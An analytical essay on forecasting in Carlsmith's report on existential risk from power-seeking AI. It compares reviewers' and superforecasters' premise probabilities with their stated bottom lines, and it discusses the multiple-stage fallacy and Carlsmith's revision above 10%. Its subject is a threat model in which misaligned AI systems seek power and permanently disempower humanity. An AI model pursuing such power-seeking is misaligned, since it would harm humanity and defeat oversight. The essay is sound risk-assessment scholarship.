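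But Christiano saw a case where multiplying goes wrong. When competent people are trying to achieve something, most of the uncertainty may be about how hard and how effectively they are trying, which affects every step. He recommended estimating the common cause directly. In Carlsmith's chain, one such cause could be how carefully AI developers behave, which affects both whether they deploy dangerous systems and whether they contain the damage afterwards. Their carefulness might be easier to estimate correctly than two conditional probabilities that both depend on it.

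Another commenter, Ben Pace, had a broader worry about the method. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had got his best results by examining one simple argument from many sides, and that Carlsmith's six uncertain steps made his task harder. Carlsmith said he was only trying to evaluate an existing argument, and that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also makes a multi-step case. Bostrom doesn't give probabilities for the steps, so a reader can't tell how large a risk the book implies.

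Bensinger suspected one more source of low estimates, though he said he didn't know whether it applied to Carlsmith. He thought that many people in the effective altruism movement start with a reasonable estimate, such as 25% or 70%, and then look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10% so they don't sound like cranks. Replying to an earlier comment of Bensinger's about low published estimates, Carlsmith had written that exaggerating the risk for the sake of caution was also a danger, and that he had tried neither to understate the risk nor to exaggerate it. Comparing a product with an overall judgment would hardly reveal this pressure, because a person who is afraid of sounding alarmist can lower both numbers.

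### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote in a note added to the report that his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was now above 10%.

The 10% figure is almost twice the original product, but he didn't hold both estimates at the same time. He wrote that his estimates had shifted since he made the report public in April 2021, and he left the six old figures in place. Based on the note alone, he may have had six new probabilities in mind that multiply to, say, 11%.

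The old figures limit what could have changed. Timelines, the first premise, is the obvious candidate because a person who expects faster AI progress should raise its probability, but even raising it to 100% would not be enough to explain the change.

| Change to the 2021 probabilities | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Timelines rises to 100% | 7.9% |
| Timelines and Incentives both rise to 100% | 9.9% |
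| Alignment difficulty alone rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment alone rises to 80% | 10.3% |
| Each of the first five rises by a seventh | 10.0% |

The last row requires the least dramatic changes. It requires 74% for Timelines, 91% for Incentives, 46% for Alignment difficulty, 74% for High-impact failures and 46% for Disempowerment. None of these is more than about 11 points above the original, and someone comparing the two lists premise by premise might not think Carlsmith had changed his mind very much.

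The new figure covers all catastrophes from power-seeking AI, including those outside the chain, so the fairer starting point is the 6% or 7% he got by adding his allowance. If he had added two points, and the whole 7% depended on Timelines, certainty about Timelines would raise the total to about 11%. So faster progress alone could just about explain the rise if he had become more than 90% sure of APS systems by 2070.

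In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith quotes his later conclusion, in which he says only that powerful AI agents are "more likely than not" to become feasible within his lifetime. He considers it plausible, to varying degrees, that these agents will be difficult to control, that they will be deployed, and that attempts to contain them will fail. The only number he gives in that conclusion is a risk greater than 10% that he lives to see AI permanently disempower humanity.

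He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), and his reason had little to do with timelines. Soon after releasing the report, he noticed that 5% overall and 65% on Timelines together meant he would have to be about 92% confident of avoiding existential catastrophe if somebody did develop the advanced systems he had described. When he imagined seeing such systems, he expected to be a good deal more scared than an 8% risk would suggest.

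So part of Carlsmith's revision came from comparing a direct judgment with a product, though he made the comparison after publishing and only for futures in which the systems exist. If his probability for the Timelines premise stayed near 65%, his revised total of more than 10% implies a risk of more than 15% in those futures, about twice what his original premises implied.

Carlsmith's explanation resembles the first bias on his list, the difficulty of imagining that earlier premises have come true. In the essay he describes someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". From a distance, this person puts the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%. But on meeting the scary model, they would jump to 50%. If they had foreseen that reaction and trusted it, their total would have been 42% from the beginning. A forecaster who estimates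 the later premises without really imagining that the earlier ones are true makes the same mistake.

All this depends on whether the fear is a good guide. Carlsmith notes that a person with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand on that account. He calls it a judgment call whether to trust his future self, and tends to do so because that self will have seen more. He wrote the explanation after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out and he had become more worried at a gut level, which may have affected his memory of the earlier change.

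Some increase would have been reasonable even if he had made no mistake. The essay gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill everybody on board, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream saying so. When the boat passes that point without seeing a sign, the risk rises to 10%. In the same way, Carlsmith's product should climb from 5.1% towards 7.9% as APS systems come to look certain. Raising it from there to more than 10% requires new evidence about the later premises, or the discovery that he had judged them badly.

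A doubling doesn't prove that Carlsmith's first estimate was wrong, but a forecaster shouldn't think one likely in advance. If there had been a 60% chance that his estimate would later rise from 5% to 10%, those cases alone would have contributed 6 points to the average of his possible later estimates, so his estimate should already have been above 5%. By this reasoning, he should have thought in 2021 that a doubling was less than 50% likely. He later wrote that "maybe" he had since received enough worrying evidence to justify the increase, but added, "alternatively: whatever, I was just wrong."

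## The twelve invited reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and he published twelve of them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, many with his replies. An academic economist wrote another but declined to make it public. Carlsmith said in the comments that he and his colleagues chose some reviewers because they expected well-developed disagreement, in one direction or the other. Others came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, or in other ways. The average estimate of twelve people chosen this way would be a poor guide to expert opinion, but the product of each reviewer's premise probabilities can still be compared with that reviewer's overall judgment.

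Open Philanthropy's questions appear in two of the completed forms, by Aschenbrenner (2021) and Garfinkel, both titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Reviewers gave a probability for each premise as they worked through the report's topics. Near the end of the form, Open Philanthropy repeated Carlsmith's six probabilities and his result of about 5%, then asked for the reviewer's own rough probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true".

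Carlsmith's public spreadsheet of the answers labels the last column differently, as the overall probability of doom by 2070, "not necessarily calculated from previous premises". A reader who sees only the spreadsheet could easily read the column as separate overall judgments about AI catastrophe in general, which the form didn't ask for.

In the table, the product comes from multiplying each reviewer's answers, and the gap is the stated bottom line divided by that product.

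| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.000022% | 0.00002% | 0.91 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | unknown | <0.001% | unknown |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% | 0.99 |
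| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% | 0.96 |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | at most 1.7% | 2% | unknown |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.99 |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% | 1.00 |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% | 1.05 |
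| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% | 1.49 |
| Soares | 85% | omitted | 95% | 95% for the last three together | | | 76.7% | >77% | about 1 or more |

Two rows are incomplete, including that of the philosopher David Wallace, who gave no probability for Catastrophe. His other five probabilities multiply to 1.7%, so his full product can't be higher. His stated 2% looks like the same number rounded, if he thought permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

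Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, skipped Alignment difficulty and gave only upper or lower limits for four other premises. If the skipped premise counts as 100% and the others take the highest values the answers allow, the product is 0.0005%, which is compatible with the reviewer's bottom line of below 0.001%. Because both figures are upper limits, the ratio between the product and the bottom line can't be calculated. According to the spreadsheet, this reviewer may have misread the last premise.

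### Eight bottom lines that match the product

Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities. Eight of them, all but Kokotajlo, stated an overall probability that equals the product of the six to within rounding, if Levinstein's 12% counts as a loose rounding of 11.4%.

The obvious explanation is that the eight reviewers multiplied their premise probabilities, and some of them clearly did. Lifland wrote out the whole calculation, and Garfinkel answered the question about his overall probability with "My answers imply a probability of .4%." Aschenbrenner listed the three premises on which he differed from Carlsmith, then reported getting about 1.3% on Carlsmith's timelines and 0.5% on his own.

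The philosopher David Thorstad's premise probabilities multiply to about one in 4.5 million, and he stated an overall probability of one in 5 million. People have no intuitive feel for the difference between one in 5 million and one in 500,000, so he is very unlikely to have matched the two figures this closely by judging them separately.

Multiplying was a sensible way to answer the form, because the question was about the chain of premises and came just after Carlsmith's own result. But an overall estimate copied from the product also contains any error in the factors, so the gap stays at 1 even if the factors are wrong.

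Aschenbrenner may have made an error of this sort. He gave Disempowerment 20%, noting that he was mostly counting catastrophic cases, and then gave only 50% to the premise that the disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If he had already left the milder cases out of the 20%, he discounted for them twice, and his product would have been about 1% without the second discount. Some of that discount was probably deliberate, since he also thought AI systems might turn out to have better values than humans. But his stated bottom line could have matched his product even if he was wrong by a factor of two here.

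The reviewers' probabilities for the premises weren't independent of Carlsmith's either. Aschenbrenner, who called himself "less steeped in the AI debate", kept Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures, introducing the last two with "I'll accept". Four reviewers, including Aschenbrenner, gave Incentives the same 80% as Carlsmith. They may have agreed with his reasons, but they had also read his number before giving their own.

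### Garfinkel expected a higher number

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote in the comments on the *Reviews* that he had been a little surprised by how small 0.4% was and "would have predicted closer to a couple percent at the time". If that means 2%, his gap was a factor of about 5, well above Kokotajlo's, but the spreadsheet doesn't show it.

Garfinkel was sympathetic to the possibility that having so many steps had biased his answer downward, even if the argument depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he was too and was thinking about how to address it.

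Routes outside the chain probably don't explain this gap, because Garfinkel seems to have been describing what he expected his six answers to imply. So either some of his probabilities were too low or his expectation was too high. Raising four of the probabilities (Timelines, Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment) by half would bring the product to 2%. If only Alignment difficulty changed, it would have to rise from 15% to about 74%.

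Garfinkel considered that 15% his main disagreement with Carlsmith, and he had reasons for it. Some failures come naturally to a technology and others don't. Engineers have to work hard to keep planes from crashing, but no sensible way of making trousers produces ones that explode. He thought it was still an open question whether a useful AI system that kills everyone would be more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers. He may have thought less about this when he formed his expectation of a couple of percent, which would be a reason to trust the product more. He also reported that expectation only after seeing the 0.4%, so it is a recollection and may be imprecise.

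Garfinkel does say in his form that he found it hard to judge High-impact failures and Disempowerment separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic, wasted resources or political unrest, and the misaligned systems involved would be frightening to very different degrees. He would have preferred to estimate permanent disempowerment directly.

His answers of 50% and 30% imply 15% for the two premises together. To reach an overall estimate of a couple of percent by changing only this pair, he would have had to estimate their joint probability directly at about 74%, and nothing else in his review suggests he was that pessimistic. The difficulty probably explains at most part of his surprise.

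Other reviewers also divided their doubts between these two premises very differently. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave them 10% and 90%, while Aschenbrenner gave them 65% and 20%. The combined probabilities are much closer, at 9% and 13%. Neel Nanda wanted to add a separate premise about warning shots, meaning AI failures that are serious enough to alarm people but leave time to respond.

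A reader who commented on the reviews had a similar surprise. The reader, who admitted being "hopelessly anchored" on the report, merged the last three premises, gave them about 95% together, and got an overall result of about 50%. The reader had expected roughly 65% to 85%, which is 1.3 to 1.7 times as high. Someone whose product matched their expectation would have had little reason to mention it, so volunteered remarks like these can't show how common such gaps are. A later survey of superforecasters asked all its participants directly.

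### Kokotajlo's 65%

Of the nine, only Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, stated a bottom line clearly different from his product. His six probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but he stated 65%. In the comments, he posted the distribution that multiplying would give him and added that his real one was "somewhat more pessimistic, for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy". The spreadsheet also attributes to him an argument from "minimal deference to pessimists".

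The fallacy can't easily explain the whole difference. Even if conditioning properly on the earlier premises would have made High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe certain, his product would rise only to 52%, because he had already given them 90%, 95% and 98%. Making Incentives certain as well would bring it to 58%. To reach 65% without changing Timelines, he would also have to raise Alignment difficulty from 75% to at least 84%.

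He may well have been willing to do that. He thought much of the optimism about AI depends on getting suitable warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get them. Without them, several of the premises would be more likely at once, including Alignment difficulty if researchers had less to learn from before the stakes were high.

Kokotajlo could also have been counting routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. If those routes make up a third of the total risk, 43.5% and 65% can both be right. The spreadsheet's label allows this reading, but the form's question doesn't. If he was answering the form as written, his two numbers conflict, and his comment suggests that he trusted the higher one.

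Minimal deference to pessimists would not raise his estimate from 43.5% to 65%. If he averaged it with a pessimist's 95%, he would have to give the pessimist about 40% of the weight. A little deference matters much more to someone who starts at 5%. Giving the same pessimist a tenth of the weight would raise 5% to 14%, but 43.5% only to about 49%.

### Lifland's two totals

The forecaster Eli Lifland put the probability that all six premises come true at 30%, and the probability of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at about 35% to 40%. The second estimate is about 1.2 to 1.3 times the first because it covers a wider event, not because it corrects for bias. By his figures, between a seventh and a quarter of the total risk comes from scenarios that the six premises don't cover, including the deployment of dangerous systems that don't look attractive to deploy.

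He also worries that the 30% and every other estimate built on Carlsmith's premises may be too low. He compares AI futures to strategy board games, where players think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, a win condition would be a stable state in which misaligned APS systems have almost no chance of appearing and taking over. One of his examples combines an agreement among the major developers to slow down, safe AI that watches for dangerous systems, and a lot of alignment research.

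Lifland thinks people imagining a catastrophe tend to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. The difference can be large when there are many developers. If twenty of them each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. A forecaster who pictures a single careful developer could miss this, and would probably consider the resulting high probabilities overconfident.

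Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state in which no actor deploys such systems, and that his report could have stressed this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-optimal future was too broad a task, because it would bring in misuse of aligned AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of this lay outside the project, but he still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe, even if they were far from ideal.

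This objection may not show that the forecast for 2070 is too low. The number of developers matters for that forecast, but a reviewer can account for it in the High-impact failures premise. Lifland himself seems to have done so, since he gave that premise 90%.

### Soares and the conditions for survival

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, used the shorter chain of premises from Carlsmith's appendix. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gave 85% to Timelines, 95% to Alignment difficulty, and 95% to the claim that deployed misaligned systems will then disempower humanity to a catastrophic degree, which multiply to 77%. Most of the chance of survival came from the possibility that AI takes longer than he expected.

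He thought even 77% was a bit low, partly because of routes outside the chain, mostly unintentional deployment, and partly because he suspected himself of the multiple-stage fallacy. To test that suspicion, he went through the six-premise version, which he guessed beforehand would give him a lower number. His quick answers were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

About half of the drop comes from Alignment difficulty, which he lowered from 95% to 90%. That was inconsistent, because he had just called Incentives certain, and conditioning on something certain shouldn't change the probability. The rest comes from splitting the short chain's final premise into two steps, which he gave 95% each, or 90% together. This is the loss that critics of long chains describe. It is small, though, since his two products differ by a factor of only 1.1, and he knew which result he was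 expecting when he picked the numbers.

A commenter on the *Reviews* suggested that his two answers of 100% shouldn't be seen as reckless, because giving a step 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, and every forecaster leaves out countless steps. If someone added ten trivial conditions to a chain, such as the universe not ending first, a forecaster who cautiously gave each one 99% would lower the final estimate by almost a tenth for no reason.

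Soares also offered a rule of thumb that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability of around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two and close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

The rule doesn't fit the evidence very well. It implies that Carlsmith's three-premise chain should have given a probability about eight times as high as his six-premise chain. The two came out nearly equal, although he had tried to keep them consistent. The reviewers who answered all six premises got products ranging from 0.000022% to 43.5%. The number of steps may have lowered all of these products somewhat, but it clearly didn't determine them.

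Soares's stronger objection concerns which outcome has to satisfy all the conditions. Any one of the six escapes in Carlsmith's appendix is enough for survival, so being reasonably uncertain about each leads to a 63 in 64 chance of surviving. Soares thought it was more natural to say that humanity survives only if several things all go right, and he gave an example:

- People have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
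- The technical problem of alignment is pretty easy (75%).
- The research community takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%).

These multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, or a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares stressed that the numbers weren't his own. He wanted to show that someone could be just as moderate about each step as Carlsmith had been and reach a very different conclusion. He thought anyone who lists what must happen for doom should also list what must happen for survival, and then reconcile the two results.

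Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that the result depends almost entirely on whether survival requires all three conditions. It probably doesn't, since humanity would have some chance with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might manage an easy version of the problem. If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival and missing any of them still leaves a 30% chance, the probability of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%. Soares's list can omit ways to survive, a problem Carlsmith's list of premises can also have with ways to die.

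Carlsmith also repeated his point that some events depend on many things, such as lightning striking you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought a good argument should show exactly as much of this structure as the claim has. The case for AI doom seemed to him to need about three separate claims: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. Soares agreed that only some arguments have this structure, but argued that in this case survival, rather than doom, needed several things to go right.

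Soares is right that the comparison is worthwhile. A person who gets 5% doom from one list and 77.5% from the other has contradicted themselves, though the lists don't show which number to change. Carlsmith said he would like to work out a version he could endorse, but he didn't assign probabilities to one in the exchange.

The two men were closer on whether the premises share causes. Like aront, Soares thought that if the early stages happen as predicted, a forecaster should trust the source of the list more about the later ones. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that the common factor might be Yudkowsky being right in general, very fast AI progress, or a society that responds badly to danger. He saw little direct connection between how easy alignment is and when powerful AI arrives, so the two would be correlated mainly because each is evidence about whose judgment to trust.

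He also sketched an argument with only two steps, in which general AI arrives by 2070 and the researchers who then expect doom turn out to be right. If a reader gives the first step 65%, and gives a 10% chance of being right to a group that expects doom with 90% probability, this alone adds almost 6 percentage points to the reader's estimate of doom. That is already higher than Carlsmith's six-premise product, and the reader needs no opinion about how alignment works to reach it.

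Soares's criticism of one premise may have led to a correction. He thought that very few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. If so, most futures that satisfy High-impact failures will also satisfy Disempowerment, and Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment is too low. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising that probability to reflect a stronger connection between the two premises.

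Soares and Carlsmith disagreed mostly because they gave the same premises different probabilities, not because of the number of steps. On the three-premise chain, Soares's product is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Timelines accounts for a factor of only 1.3, alignment difficulty (95% against 35%) for 2.7, and the final premise (95% against 20%) for almost 5. Carlsmith explained that he was more optimistic on many separate questions, so he saw a real chance that premises Soares put above 90% were false.

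Much of the difference on the final premise comes from disagreement about whether people would respond well to a warning shot. Soares pointed to COVID-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments wouldn't even ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but he thought that if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the backlash could include research bans and threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares conceded that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he didn't expect one, because a system able to kill 50 million people could probably kill everybody.

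## Superforecasters who answered the same premises

In 2022 a second group gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to have some of them review his report and answer its questions themselves. They also predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely it was to ruin humanity's future. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy also employed Carlsmith, but this doesn't seem to have biased the forecasters towards his answers, since most of theirs were far below 5%.

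Twenty-one superforecasters answered the questions alone in autumn 2022. The results list ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where forecasters could work as a team and challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters added their judgments. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a final update and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

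The survey was very similar to the one the earlier reviewers had completed, except for a new question near the end. After a short description of the multiple-stage fallacy, forecasters were asked whether the product of their six probabilities differed significantly from the figure they would have given directly and, if so, in which direction.

Both figures in this question concern catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true". A forecaster whose direct figure is higher therefore can't be counting routes outside the chain, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong. That makes the question a better test than most such comparisons. But it came after the forecasters had judged the premises, and someone who has just calculated 0.4% may find it hard to say what they would have answered otherwise. Mentioning a bias towards low numbers first may also have encouraged forecasters to say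 that their direct figure was higher. Asking half of them for an overall probability before they saw the premises would have been a cleaner test.

Carlsmith's public spreadsheet of the results doesn't include the answers to this question. It lists each forecaster's six probabilities from 2022 and an overall probability, so anyone can multiply the six together.

### The 21 rows

The last three columns have the same meaning as in the table of Carlsmith's invited reviewers.

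| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 90% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.00001% | 0.000009% | 0.89 |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 60% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Expert 3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 98% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 0.99 |
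| Expert 4 | 67.5% | 72% | 70% | 7% | 5% | 6% | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| Expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 12% | 20% | 0.16% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| Expert 6 | 9% | 95% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 95% | 0.041% | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| Expert 7 | 80% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0.80% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| Expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.001% | 1% | 50% | 0.0000018% | 0.000002% | 1.1 |
| Expert 9 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 15% | 10% | 0.41% | 15% | 37 |
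| Expert 10 | 91.5% | 89% | 49% | 0.054% | 29% | 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 21 |
| Non-expert 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 98% | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 95% | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 95% | 0.012% | "Less than 1%" | unknown |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 70% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 0.38% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 100% | 0.23% | 0.2% | 0.87 |
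| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 99% | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 0.50% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | none | 5% | below 0.5% | below 0.5%, or 5% | unknown | "Well below .5%" | unknown |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 15% | 1% | 75% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Non-expert 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" | unknown |
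| Non-expert 11 | 35% | 85% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 99% | 0.29% | 0.3% | 1.0 |

Eighteen rows contain a number for every premise and for the bottom line. In 13 of them, the bottom line matches the product of the premises to within rounding. These include Non-expert 9, despite its gap of 2, because the product is just over 0.05% and rounds to 0.1%. Four bottom lines are higher than the product and one is lower.

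As with the first group of reviewers, most of these forecasters probably got their overall estimates by multiplying their premise probabilities. Expert 8's 0.000002%, like Thorstad's one in 5 million, is too small to reach by feel. The match for Expert 2 is weaker evidence, since the zeros in that row may be small numbers that somebody rounded down.

A match also doesn't mean the forecaster would have answered "no" to the new question. Garfinkel's stated 0.4% matched his product, but he had expected closer to a couple of percent. The forecasters in the 13 matching rows could have had similar reactions.

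### The five rows that don't match

Non-expert 6 is the only forecaster whose overall estimate (12%) is lower than the product of their premises (16%). The six premises together make up the event being estimated, so the two numbers conflict. This forecaster gave both Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures 100%, and lowering each to 87% would bring the product to 12%. They may have had second thoughts about those two answers when making the overall estimate.

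Non-expert 1 gave an overall estimate of 5%, but their six answers multiply to 2.8%. Perhaps they rounded to the nearest 5%, as Carlsmith did with his own results. They may instead have anchored on Carlsmith's 5%, if this survey also repeated it just before asking for an overall estimate.

Expert 10's gap of 21 is partly an artefact of averaging. This forecaster answered each question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness". The double entries distorted the spreadsheet's medians, so Carlsmith replaced each pair with its average. But averaged factors don't generally multiply to the average of the products. If one set of answers is 100% and 100% and the other is 0% and 0%, the two products average 50%, while the averaged factors multiply to only 25%.

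With the averages in Expert 10's row, this effect could produce a gap of at most about 6. A gap that large would require one of the two original sets to have the highest probability the averages allow on every premise, and the other set the lowest. The stated 0.1% may be 0.05% rounded up, which would leave a gap of about 10 to explain. Averaging and rounding could therefore account for most of the discrepancy, but at least one of the two original overall estimates was probably higher than the product of its premise probabilities.

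Experts 4 and 9 have by far the largest real gaps. Expert 4 put the risk at 5%, or 1 in 20, but that expert's answers multiply to 0.007%, about 1 in 14,000. Expert 9 put the risk at 15%, but the answers multiply to 0.4%.

Routes outside the chain can't plausibly explain either row. They would have to make up 97% of the risk for Expert 9 and 99.9% for Expert 4, but Carlsmith thought they made up at most about half. The survey also asked only for the risk from worlds where all six premises are true.

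Expert 9's overall estimate of 15% fails the smallest-factor check because it is higher than the 10% they gave for Catastrophe. Expert 4 barely passes, with an overall estimate equal to the smallest factor. The product can only be that high if every other factor is 100%, but Expert 4 gave three of the other premises about 70% and two others 6% and 7%.

### Were the late premises judged on their own?

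In both rows, the overall estimate equals the answer for Disempowerment (5% for Expert 4 and 15% for Expert 9). This could be a coincidence, or the forecasters may have read the Disempowerment question as asking how likely disempowerment was overall, rather than how likely it was once misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

Suppose Expert 4 meant the last three answers as overall chances. Expert 4's first three premises together have a 34% chance. A 7% overall chance of high-impact failures then implies a conditional probability of 7/34, or about 21%, and a 5% overall chance of disempowerment implies one of 5/7, or about 71%. The 6% for Catastrophe is slightly too high to be an overall chance, since catastrophic disempowerment can't be more likely than disempowerment, but it is close enough to 5% to suggest that Expert 4 thought nearly every disempowerment would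 be catastrophic. On this reading the risk is 5%, which matches the stated figure.

The same correction works less well for Expert 9. If the 40%, 15% and 10% given for the last three premises are overall chances, the conditional probabilities are 58%, 38% and 67%, and the corrected product is 10%. This reduces the gap from a factor of 37 to a factor of 1.5. Ignoring the earlier premises can't by itself make the overall estimate higher than the smallest premise probability, so Expert 9 must have made another mistake too, perhaps giving the chance of disempowerment and forgetting to ask whether it would be a catastrophe.

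Two other forecasters seem to have been unsure what the later questions meant. Non-expert 10 gave the bottom line as "20% or around 0%". This forecaster's premises multiply to 0.0002%, which fits "around 0%", while 20% is their answer for Catastrophe. The 20% may apply to a world where disempowerment has already happened, and the near-zero figure to the world as it is now. Non-expert 8 gave two answers for Catastrophe, below 0.5% or 5%. The original data listed 0.01% for several of this forecaster's answers, but Carlsmith changed them because he thought the written review supported different ones.

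Most of the group did understand that at least the last premise was conditional. If Disempowerment and Catastrophe were both overall chances, Catastrophe could never be higher. It is higher in 15 of the 18 complete rows, often by a lot, though by only one percentage point for Expert 4. Non-expert 5, for example, gave 4% to Disempowerment and 100% to Catastrophe, which makes sense only if the 100% is conditional on disempowerment.

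This check can't detect a forecaster who conditions but adjusts too little, a problem Carlsmith warned about in his report. Someone who should have raised Disempowerment from 5% to 40%, but only raised it to 15%, would look the same as someone who thought 15% was right.

Expert 1's answers may contain a much larger error than Expert 4's, even though Expert 1's overall estimate matches the product. This forecaster gave 0.1% to both Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Taken literally, the second answer means that if AI systems permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, there would be only one chance in a thousand that this was an existential catastrophe. A few people might believe that, but it seems at least as likely that Expert 1 put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and entered it for both premises. In that case, the stated 0.000009% is about 11,000 times too low as a summary of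 this person's views. The gap is still close to 1 because the forecaster multiplied the two figures.

### Disagreement over what counts as a catastrophe

The answers for Catastrophe fall into two clusters. Eleven of the 21 forecasters gave it 75% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less, if both of Non-expert 8's answers count as low. The other two said 50%. Six of the eight low answers came from AI experts, although experts made up slightly less than half the group.

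Misreading could explain some of the low answers, but a forecaster could also understand the premise and still think it unlikely. Whether AI rule would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what one thinks makes the future valuable. Aschenbrenner, an earlier reviewer, gave this premise 50%, partly because he thought AI systems might have better values than humans. Carlsmith regards the premise as substantially a question of philosophy and ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to superforecasters on it.

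Carlsmith had already written in the report that the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 seemed less ambiguous than the probability of catastrophe. Leaving out the last premise raises the median of the superforecasters' 18 products only slightly, from 0.2% to just under 0.3%, but it changes some individual results much more. Expert 9's chance of disempowerment is 4.1%, about ten times the six-premise product, and Expert 7's is 4.0% instead of 0.8%.

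### Why the medians don't multiply

Sources usually give the superforecasters' estimate as a median for each premise and a median for the overall judgment. The product of the premise medians is higher than the median overall judgment in one round and lower in the other.

| | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters, 2022 medians | Superforecasters, 2023 medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
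| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated bottom line | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gap | about 1 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

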